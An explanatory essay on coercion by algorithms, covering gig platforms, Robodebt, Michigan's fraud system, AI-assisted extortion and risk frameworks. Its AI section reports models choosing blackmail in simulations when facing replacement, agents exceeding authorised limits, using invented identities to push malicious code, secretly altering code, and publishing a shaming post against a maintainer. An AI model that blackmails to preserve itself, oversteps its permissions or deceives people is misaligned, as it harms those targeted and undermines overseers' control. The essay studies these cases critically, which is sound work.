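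Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common among conversations that users had rated, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that companies use to score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

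## When does an automated decision coerce?

People cannot ignore a system that stops their benefits or shuts them out of work the way they can ignore a chatbot's arguments. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that coercion by algorithms had been discussed less than manipulation in work on AI risk, and this still seems broadly true. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) defines coercion but mostly discusses manipulation. Smith, Guo and colleagues wrote in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) that they knew of no earlier study of coercion between AI agents. Labour researchers use the idea more readily. For example, the book chapter *Algorithmic Coercion* (2025) describes how Chinese food-delivery platforms control their couriers.

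An automated decision might coerce in three ways. An institution can attach a penalty to a score, as Washington's school district did when it dismissed low-rated teachers. It can also control which options a person sees, or make a demand that is so hard to contest that giving in is the sensible choice.

A costly appeal can pressure someone into paying a debt he doesn't owe. In a hypothetical case, an agency wrongly bills a man for $400. He has a 60 percent chance of winning an appeal, so appealing is worth $240 to him on average. But he would lose $300 in wages finding old payslips and waiting on the phone, so he reasons correctly when he decides to pay.

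### Can a search engine coerce by hiding results?

Carroll and colleagues start from Wood's definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. They note that search engines determine which options their users have. They argue that if a user relies on those options, an engine that hides some results to serve its own objectives could be exerting coercive power.

Suppose a nurse moves to a town where one website lists nearly all the flats for rent. The site earns a commission from one landlord, so it shows her his flat and hides nine others, and she signs his lease. The other flats were still available, although the site made it look as if she had only one choice. If a friend had told her about one of them, the site would have lost its influence over her. Information like that would not help the driver with the disabled car.

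The site influences the nurse through what she doesn't know, so this looks more like deception or manipulation than coercion. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) classify keeping someone unaware of an available option as a form of deception.

The argument works better if tenants can apply only through the site, because the nurse then cannot rent a hidden flat even if she hears about it. If the site offers to show her more flats only once she hands over her bank records, it is using its control of her options to make her do something. A site could also coerce a hotel or shop that depends on its listings by threatening to rank the business lower unless it pays a higher commission. Hiding results therefore coerces a person only if she depends on the site and knows what it will do if she refuses its demand.

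### A threat to what a person can do and be

London and Heidari's account of coercion builds on the *capability approach* of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's freedom by what they are able to do and be. In this account, the ways of living open to a person depend on her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Someone coerces her if he uses force, or threatens to leave her with a worse set of options, so that she chooses as he wants, and he has no independent right to restrict her in this way.

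They set two minimum conditions for treating a person acceptably. The first is that she must still be able to live above a basic threshold in matters such as health and safety. The second protects her best available lives, meaning those that no other option improves on in one respect without being worse in another. If *v* scores a life on each of her goals, then for every best life *b* in *Q*, there must be some *b′* in *Q′* such that:

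*v*(*b′*) ≥ *v*(*b*) on every goal

For example, a courier cares about her income and about time with her daughter. Evening work scores 3 for income and 2 for time, while morning work scores 2 and 3. The platform then threatens to give her fewer evening orders unless she also works weekends. Working only evenings would now score 2 for income and 2 for time, and working evenings and weekends would score 3 and 1. None of her remaining options is at least as good as the original evening work on both goals, so the platform fails the second condition.

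She could still switch to mornings, which are as good as before. By Wood's definition, she may therefore have an acceptable way to refuse, in which case the platform has not coerced her. London and Heidari's account includes a loss that Wood's leaves out, but it also requires deciding whether the platform had a right to make the threat, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

In one of London and Heidari's examples, ransomware locks a person's files until she pays. This is clearly coercive because the criminals have no right to lock them. London and Heidari also suggest that once hiring has moved online, firms could coerce jobseekers by demanding more private data in return for access to vacancies. A firm could reply that it has the right to set terms for its own service, but this reply is weaker if nearly every employer in the area recruits through that firm.

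Their definition of coercion excludes restrictions that someone has a right to impose. This is not entirely consistent with a footnote in which they accept that prison officials may justifiably coerce inmates. The footnote seems closer to ordinary usage, since a lawful threat can leave a person with as little choice as an unlawful one.

### Uber's penalties and its prompts

Platform workers made up as much as 12 percent of the global labour force in 2022, according to an estimate cited in *Selling the Self* (2025). Algorithms on these platforms help hire, evaluate, discipline and dismiss workers. Uber is the best-known case, partly because drivers have taken it to court.

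Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers' online forums and interviewed drivers for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). Drivers generally had to accept a trip before they knew its destination or what it would pay. Those who declined too many trips, or whose average passenger rating fell below about 4.6 out of 5, risked *deactivation*, the closure of their Uber accounts.

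The UK Supreme Court examined Uber's controls on its drivers in *Uber v Aslam* (2021). Drivers who turned down too many trips received a series of warnings. If they continued, the app logged them out and kept them out for ten minutes. The court compared this to docking an employee's pay, because the driver could not earn through Uber during that time. It ruled that the drivers were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The case concerned employment status, so the court did not decide whether Uber had coerced the drivers, and the evidence dated from 2016.

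The warnings fit Nozick's conditions for coercion fairly well. Uber told drivers the penalty for refusing more trips and could plainly impose it, and some drivers presumably accepted trips for that reason. It is less clear whether the penalty left them no acceptable alternative. Ten minutes is a small loss, and a driver with a rival's app could work for the rival instead. Deactivation is a much greater threat to someone who has borrowed money for a car and has no other job.

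A driver who saw Uber's prompt to keep driving towards a $330 target could log off without penalty, so the prompt did not coerce her, though it may have manipulated drivers who didn't recognise the tactic. Uber also lined up the next passenger before a trip ended, which was a default much like the ticked box in the lender's app. But if turning that passenger down lowered the driver's acceptance rate, the default also carried a threat.

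Hiding a trip's destination and penalising refusals reinforced each other. A driver might decline a trip despite the penalty if she could see that it would lose her money, or wait for a better offer if she could refuse freely. Without the information or the freedom, she had to take whatever trip she was offered. The arrangement involved both manipulation and coercion, because the missing information impaired her judgement and the penalty made it harder to act on.

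Pay has also become harder for drivers to predict. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. After Uber introduced a pricing system in 2023 that varied fares and pay separately, Uber's median share of fares rose from about 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it exceeded half. Adjusted for inflation, drivers' average hourly pay before costs fell from about £22 to £19. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical, and comparing earnings before and after the change cannot rule out other causes, such as more drivers competing for work. Lower pay is not in itself coercion. It is closer to exploitation if Uber can pay less because drivers have no better options, and opaque pay makes it harder for drivers to tell whether this is happening.

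In 2025, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch made the broader accusation that seven American platforms, including Uber, use algorithms to extract labour while avoiding their legal obligations (reported in Tech Policy Press' *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis*). Existing law doesn't always fit the problem. To count as forced labour, for example, work must be involuntary and someone must coerce the worker into it. Anti-Slavery International (2025) interviewed a small group of platform workers in two jurisdictions, found both conditions difficult to establish in this kind of work, and called for more research.

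Platforms and workers may also disagree about whether a person or software made the decision to deactivate an account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that in most of them the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain its decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further and requires a person to make any decision to close a worker's account.

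Closing a driver's account is not normally a way to get her to do anything, so it does not coerce her. But it makes the threat of closure credible to other drivers. A driver who doesn't know what Uber's software treats as fraud may also avoid innocent behaviour, such as cancelling a trip when she feels unsafe. *Digital Domination* (2025) similarly argues that algorithms can constrain people without interfering with them. Some philosophers call it *domination* when a person is subject to a power she cannot check, whether or not anyone uses it. *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (Wright, 2022) summarises an argument by James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad that algorithms create this relationship between bosses and platform workers. "Domination" is a better description than "coercion" of the situation of a driver who has an excellent rating and has never received a warning.

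### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

A government can usually do more than a platform to enforce its demands. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated scheme called Robodebt to find and recover supposed social security overpayments. The scheme used fixed rules, not machine learning. A later public inquiry described the automation as extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

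The department that paid benefits compared the earnings people had reported to it with what employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, explained that the system asked people to fill in the details. If they didn't respond or left gaps, it spread the income in the tax records evenly over the period of employment.

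Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first six months of the year, or $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her employer's record mistakenly shows the job lasting all year. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight.

To keep the calculation simple, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. With an income of $1,000, she would lose $450 of it. The software therefore concludes that she owes:

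13 × $450 = $5,850

In the system's early months, an automatic recovery fee of 10 percent could have raised her calculated debt to $6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her apparent income for the months when she worked, but that doesn't help her, because she wasn't claiming benefits then. Glenn found that the method sometimes favoured people with irregular earnings and sometimes overstated their debts.

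In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the scheme's unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It deducted money from later benefits, took tax refunds and recovered money from bank accounts. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

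Whether Robodebt coerced someone depends on how the government got the money. Some people probably paid because they believed they owed it. Others may have doubted the debt but paid to avoid debt collectors, which is coercion. Still others might have done nothing and lost their tax refunds. The government used force against them but did not get them to act. The court's totals don't separate these groups, so they can't be used to count the people who were coerced.

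The baseline is easier to settle here than in the case of the disabled car. A government can normally claim a right to collect what people owe, but this one admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. Its threat to collect them was therefore a threat to do something it had no right to do, which satisfies both Wertheimer's test and London and Heidari's.

It is harder to say whether the scheme was also deceptive, because deception has to be deliberate. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, another judge, Murphy (2021), approved the first settlement, worth A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then uncovered thousands of documents. They showed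 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and that the proposal to the Cabinet falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Beach concluded that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. The government agreed in 2025 to a second settlement, for up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved it in June 2026, so no trial tested what individual officials knew.

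Glenn's report shows how a review can miss such a problem. In 2017 he checked whether the system calculated correctly from its data, and he was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. But in 2021 Murphy declared that a debt was invalid if the department had no evidence for it beyond an average, so a correctly calculated debt could still be invalid.

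### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of dishonesty as well as asking for money back. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which searched for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers'. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, much as Robodebt did, and then sent her a questionnaire. She had ten days to answer, often through an online account she had stopped checking once she found work. If she didn't answer, the system recorded fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

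The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the computer alone had found fraud between 2013 and 2015. It reversed the finding in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent. Some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake rather than through fraud. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for losing their money without a fair chance to respond. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

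A threat can coerce only someone who knows about it, so a woman who never saw the questionnaire was not coerced by it, even though the state took her money. Someone was coerced if they knew about the accusation, believed it was wrong, and agreed to repay the benefits because losing an appeal might cost five times as much. Michigan's figures show how often the accusations were wrong, but not how many people agreed to repay to avoid that risk.

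Automation can also make people give up benefits they are entitled to. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a case in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to automate its welfare system, replacing local caseworkers with online forms and call centres. The state denied more than a million applications over three years, 54 percent more than in the previous three. It could treat a missing document or a missed call as "failure to cooperate". One woman, Omega Young, lost her medical coverage after missing an appointment while she was in hospital with cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

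Eubanks argues that such systems continue an old practice of making poor people prove that they deserve help. Most of the harm in Indiana was wrongful denial, which is not coercion unless officials used the threat of denial to make people act. If officials made applying difficult so that fewer people would claim benefits, that was closer to coercion, though Young's case alone is not enough to establish their purpose.

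### Is the software or the institution coercing people?

One objection is that states and employers imposed conditions long before computers. Tax offices threatened fines, and foremen threatened dismissal. On this view, the institution is coercing people, and the software only carries out the coercion.

Robodebt's history gives this objection considerable support. According to Glenn, staff began applying the new approach by hand in July 2015, a year before the online system started, and investigated 100,000 discrepancies this way. Officials chose to rely on averaging, and ministers approved the scheme. A clerk with a calculator could have produced the same unlawful debt. Blaming the algorithm would also let the officials and ministers escape responsibility.

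Automation changed how many people the department could investigate. Before Robodebt, it found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year but investigated only the 20,000 or so that seemed most serious, because each took staff time. With Robodebt, it expected to carry out 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times as many. The need for staff time had crudely protected people with small or doubtful debts. Once letters and calculations cost almost nothing, the department had much less reason to leave those people alone.

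Some of the savings came from moving the work to the people under review. The department stopped using its legal powers to ask employers for pay records and told recipients to find them, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. Joel Townsend, who directs the law clinics at Monash University, told the legal magazine LSJ that the system effectively shifted the burden of proof onto recipients. Murphy stressed that many of them were poorly placed to challenge a debt. The first letters did not include a phone number for the team that handled these reviews.

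People could appeal to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. But each win cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept using the same rule for everyone else. A supervisor who loses the same argument with several employees may become more careful, but software will repeat a rejected calculation until someone changes the rule.

The institution made the threats, so none of this means that the software coerced anyone. Automation let the institution issue threats cheaply and made them hard to answer. This is a reason to hold the institution to a higher standard when it automates, since it can do more harm before anyone notices a mistake. Automation can also fail to save money. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By June 2026, according to The New Daily (2026),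 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such schemes.

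Even so, changing who does the work can remove much of the pressure. The man with the $400 bill gave in because an appeal worth $240 would have cost him $300. If the agency had to obtain his pay records itself and his costs fell to $50, he would have good reason to appeal.

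## Can AI be used to make threats, and do AI systems make them?

In 2024 it was unclear how much AI would help blackmailers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, called AI's coercive capabilities "largely hypothetical" and concentrated on persuasion, for which there was already evidence. They thought AI would need better robotics before it could threaten anyone physically. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expected coercion by AI sooner. In a chapter that El-Sayed also led, they saw increasing potential for blackmail and threats through text and images, and thought AI systems had particular scope to make credible threats in finance.

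Since then, criminals have repeatedly used AI to threaten people. But nearly all the evidence of AI systems making threats without being asked to comes from simulations.

### What a threat needs

A threat needs a harm that the target finds credible, a demand, and a reason to think that meeting the demand will prevent the harm. Suppose a man receives a message saying that his private emails will go to his employer unless he pays $1,500. He would give $10,000 to be certain of keeping them private. He puts the chance of exposure at 60 percent if he refuses and 30 percent if he pays. Paying is therefore worth:

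(0.6 − 0.3) × $10,000 = $3,000

That is twice the demand, so he pays. If he comes to think the sender will publish the emails anyway, the chance is 60 percent whether or not he pays, so paying is worth nothing.

AI can affect most of these numbers. It can raise the $10,000 by searching stolen files for the most damaging material or by fabricating something worse. It can also estimate what the man can afford. An agent able to carry out the harm itself would make the threat more believable. The largest change may be in how much effort each attempt takes. If one recipient in 500 pays $1,000, each message brings in $2 on average. A blackmailer wouldn't spend an hour writing a personal letter for $2, but might have a program write 500 of them.

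AI does much less to make a blackmailer trustworthy. Fabrication may even make paying less sensible, because someone who can generate one fake picture can generate another. A frightened person with a short deadline may not reason this way, and a blackmailer who relies on panic to prevent such reasoning is manipulating the victim as well as coercing them.

### Faked images and sexual extortion

In sexual extortion, or *sextortion*, an offender threatens to publish nude or sexual images of someone unless the victim sends money or more extreme images. An offender without a real image used to have little to threaten with, but can now make a fake with an image generator. AI is close to essential in such a case, although skilled photo editing could sometimes have done the same. The victim knows the picture is fake, but the offender coerces her with the prospect that her classmates or family will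 believe it is real.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to find and remove child sexual abuse images online, counted 397 cases of sextortion in 2025, according to The Star's *Websites selling child sex abuse doubled in 2025, watchdog says* (2026). That was 127 percent more than the year before. The total doesn't separate faked images from real ones, and it probably misses many cases because shame may keep victims from reporting a threat.

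The IWF and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, a service for children who want to report sexual images of themselves. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the safeguarding board ESCB (2026). The 397 reports are a separate count from the sextortion cases. They made up about a fifth of the 1,894 submissions recorded for 2025 in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. Some of these children were probably facing threats. Others may have found that a classmate had made the picture out of spite, and the counts don't separate the two groups.

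Counts of AI-generated abuse images are a poor measure of extortion, because offenders may never have used most of the images to threaten anyone. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14 percent. That year the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States received more than 21.3 million reports of abusive material, and well over a million of them involved AI-made images. According to The Star, better detection by technology companies may explain part of the increase in reports. The evidence shows that sextortion and suspected fakes are both increasing, but not how much of the extortion depends on AI. Removing an image early reduces the harm an offender can threaten, whether or not the image is real.

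### Ransoms for stolen data

Extortion of organisations is easier to trace to AI, because developers can see some of what criminals do with their products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and helped tailor the demands psychologically. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of between $75,000 and $500,000, while Anthropic wrote that some exceeded $500,000. Neither figure shows how much the criminal received.

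AI contributed to almost every part of this threat, but it mainly saved labour. Anthropic judged that the operation would otherwise have needed a team. The company also caught a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files, to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought this seller could not have built working versions without Claude, although more skilled criminals had been writing ransomware without AI for years.

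Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later cases, including suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. In one theft from a software company, AI agents did nearly all the work and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A thief with such data can threaten to expose the customers as well as the company. Another criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, from either the victim or other buyers.

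Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of crime predates AI but says AI has increased its scale and severity. These cases don't show how common AI-assisted extortion is, because the company chose notable ones and could include only misuse it had detected. They do show that people's use of AI to coerce others is no longer "largely hypothetical", and the forecast by Gabriel and colleagues has proved more accurate.

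### Control of a partner through the home

A physical threat can be made without a robot. The lender that disabled the driver's car needed only a remote switch, and connected devices make something similar possible at home. Suppose a man has set up the door lock, heating and cameras under his own account, and he tells his partner that she will find the door locked if she visits her sister. His control of the lock makes the threat credible, the cameras let him check whether she went, and she has reason to believe that he won't lock her out if she stays in. Once she has spent a night locked out, he may not have to repeat the threat, because threats can be implied, as Gabriel and colleagues point out.

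An ordinary app can lock a door and show a camera's feed, so none of this depends on AI, though AI could save him some of the work of watching her. His power comes mainly from controlling the account, so giving her equal control of the devices would probably help more than restricting AI. People can use the equipment this way, but the example is not evidence of how often they do.

Outsiders may also gain control of devices in people's homes. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals who had attacked an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' electric-car chargers.

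### Models that chose blackmail in simulations

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents in simulated workplaces. It wanted to know whether models that normally refuse harmful requests would still behave well when their goals or continued operation were at risk, and whether any failures were limited to one company's models. Models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives rates for five of the models: 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The range across all 16 may be wider.

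The researchers stressed they had deliberately limited the models' options to force a choice between failure and harm. Systems in real use generally have other options, such as raising the problem with someone. The rates therefore describe how models behave in an unusual situation, not how often that situation arises. If it arose once in ten million tasks and a model then chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, there would be about one attempt every ten days at a million tasks a day, and 96 attempts a day at a billion.

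The tests were meant to find out whether training had ruled out blackmail even under pressure, and in these models it had not. The tests left the models few options, but that is not a reason to dismiss the results, because the models could have accepted failure. Similarly, the prospect of dismissal would hardly excuse an employee who blackmailed her manager to keep her job.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) traced the cause to the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which they concluded had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had given no practice in using tools as an agent does. In the blackmail test, the model seemed to treat the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and to fall back on how AI characters behave in its training text. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude,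 which is one sign of this. The explanation gives sceptics some support, since a model that is continuing a story may not be trying to preserve itself, though this would make little difference to a person who received the threat.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations similar to those in three misconduct tests, one of which measured blackmail. Its average rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, reduced misconduct as much and carried over better to other situations.

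A model can also score well on these tests but misbehave in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tests like these, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in 14 newer models from six developers. In simulations, some models secretly changed code, helped a user conceal fraud, mislabelled records or coached people to disclose confidential information. These failures are serious, but none is a threat. The researchers were searching for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenarios to some of the models, so the rates can't be used to rank models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs,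 but it remarked in 12 of the 20 that it might be in a test.

### Pressure on real people

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. According to Willison (2026), the agent was autonomous enough to respond with a link to a blog post attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

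Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, but it fits the definition of coercion only loosely. The agent had already published the attack, so he couldn't prevent it by giving in. At most, he could have hoped to get a retraction or avoid another post. The post looks more like retaliation and public shaming than a threat.

It is also uncertain how far a person directed the agent. According to The Decoder, its anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised. His account may be true, but it also makes him look less culpable. Shambaugh thought it made little difference whether a person was behind the attack. That is probably right for the target, but the operator's role matters for prevention, because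 a malicious operator needs to be deterred, while a careless one needs to supervise the agent.

A more elaborate case occurred in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions on the internet directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented online identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. This was attempted deception rather than coercion, because the agent relied on false identities and not on a penalty for refusing.

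Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It is unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, disputed that the system had gone rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised.

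Errors in the instructions had led some agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits, much as the blackmail tests had left models few options. But in other runs, agents broke the limits even though their instructions were enough to solve the challenge as intended, so the lack of an alternative cannot explain what they did in those runs.

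## How do risk frameworks and laws define the danger?

Most current frameworks have a heading for manipulation, but few have one for coercion. A loose label, such as "coercion" for the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, matters little in a discussion of one incident. Labels matter more when a company uses a list of risks to decide what to test, or when a regulator decides whether a practice is illegal, because both may overlook an act that fits no heading.

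### Where taxonomies file manipulation and coercion

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) classifies harms by their effects. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks and identifies five types of harm: demeaning portrayals of social groups, unfair distribution of resources, worse service for some groups, damage to relations between people, and damage to society.

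The scheme by Shelby and colleagues spreads manipulation and coercion across several categories. Coercive control of a partner comes under technology-facilitated violence, emotional manipulation under diminished health and well-being, and coercive data practices under privacy violations. Charging people different prices for the same product counts as an economic loss, which belongs to a different type of harm. One case they cite resembles that of the car disabled by a lender. After a woman left a controlling partner, the air conditioning in her car switched off while she was driving. The manufacturer's support line helped her discover that a second person was connected to the car's app.

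A lender that stops a borrower's car uses the same kind of power, but a company reviewing a loan product would probably check the section on economic loss and not the one on violence. A countdown that hurries a driver into a loan she would have chosen anyway is also hard to classify, since she loses nothing by it and may not be upset. The closest category is loss of agency, which mainly covers profiling and recommendations. The scheme is more useful for identifying who is harmed than for recognising a method of influence. Shelby and colleagues accept that harms overlap, and they found more than one type in about 80 percent of the articles. They finished sorting the literature in July 2022, so the large chatbot experiments came too late to be included.

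El-Sayed and colleagues classify influence by its method. They divide it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, which includes deception. They then identify six mechanisms by which a text-generating model can persuade people, and rank them by the risk of process harm, which is harm from the method of influence itself.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
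|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", simulating feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with the user | Intermediate |
| Altered choice environment | Defaults, leaving out relevant facts | Intermediate |
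| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to her mood | Lower |

They concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is underweight. A developer can check whether its model frightens or misleads people, even though it can't foresee every such outcome.

El-Sayed and colleagues ranked the mechanisms by judgement and say the ranking is not an exact science. They put personalisation last because fitting honest reasons to a person's interests does not wrong them. They add that personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, and later evidence suggests that this effect deserves more weight. In the airline test by Jiang and colleagues, the wrong lay in combining a customer's lack of money with a hidden sales goal. A company that checked the six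 mechanisms one by one could underrate that combination.

Their definition of manipulation is also looser than the philosophers'. They quote Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, for whom manipulation is intentional and covert, but their own definition requires neither intent nor concealment. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade that person's decision-making. A chatbot that learned to show countdowns would meet this definition even if nobody had planned it. This is sensible for testing models, because a tester can examine an output more easily than an intention.

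They describe coercion as open and manipulation as covert, and set physical coercion and exploitation aside. Yet their list of manipulative strategies includes threats, such as an AI system saying it will end the conversation unless the user complies. Classifying threats as manipulation obscures how they work. A developer looking for manipulation would train a classifier to spot false claims and emotional pressure. That classifier could miss a threat like "Your car will restart when you sign," which contains neither, and the driver who signs may be reasoning well.

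*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection of such schemes, a database of the same name that lists 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Some entries describe the same danger. The researchers built the database because people use different words for the same concern and sometimes use one word for several concerns.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the seven domains and 24 subdomains that the repository uses to sort its entries. Manipulation comes up in five subdomains: political influence at scale, fraud and scams, overreliance on AI, AI systems pursuing their own goals, and dangerous capabilities. Anyone measuring how much has been written about it would have to search all five. None of the definitions uses the word "coercion". Blackmail falls under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation",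 although threatening to publish someone's real emails is not fraud. The AI Incident Database, which uses the same categories, lists 193 incidents under that heading, but the total doesn't separate victims who were deceived from those who gave in to threats.

Robodebt would be even harder to classify. The closest subdomain is probably loss of human agency, which covers AI decisions that reduce people's control over their lives, but its definition includes neither demands nor penalties. The gap may come from the 74 frameworks rather than the people who sorted them, since Carroll and colleagues had already noticed how little the field discussed coercion.

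The repository's second classification records whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after release. It is more helpful than the subdomains because it would distinguish a countdown that a manager ordered from one that a chatbot learned to use.

### How the EU AI Act defines manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several practices, including harmful manipulation in paragraph 1(a) and the exploitation of vulnerabilities in paragraph 1(b). The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its interpretation of them in the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*.

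To find a breach of paragraph (a), a regulator must establish four things:

1. Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system.
2. The system deployed subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They did so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and led them to decide as they otherwise would not have.
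4. This caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

If the lender with the false countdown operated in the EU, its trained chatbot would count as an AI system under the Act, and both the developer and the lender could be responsible. A plain timer on a web page would not count, because the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. This exclusion would also make it hard to apply the Act to Robodebt.

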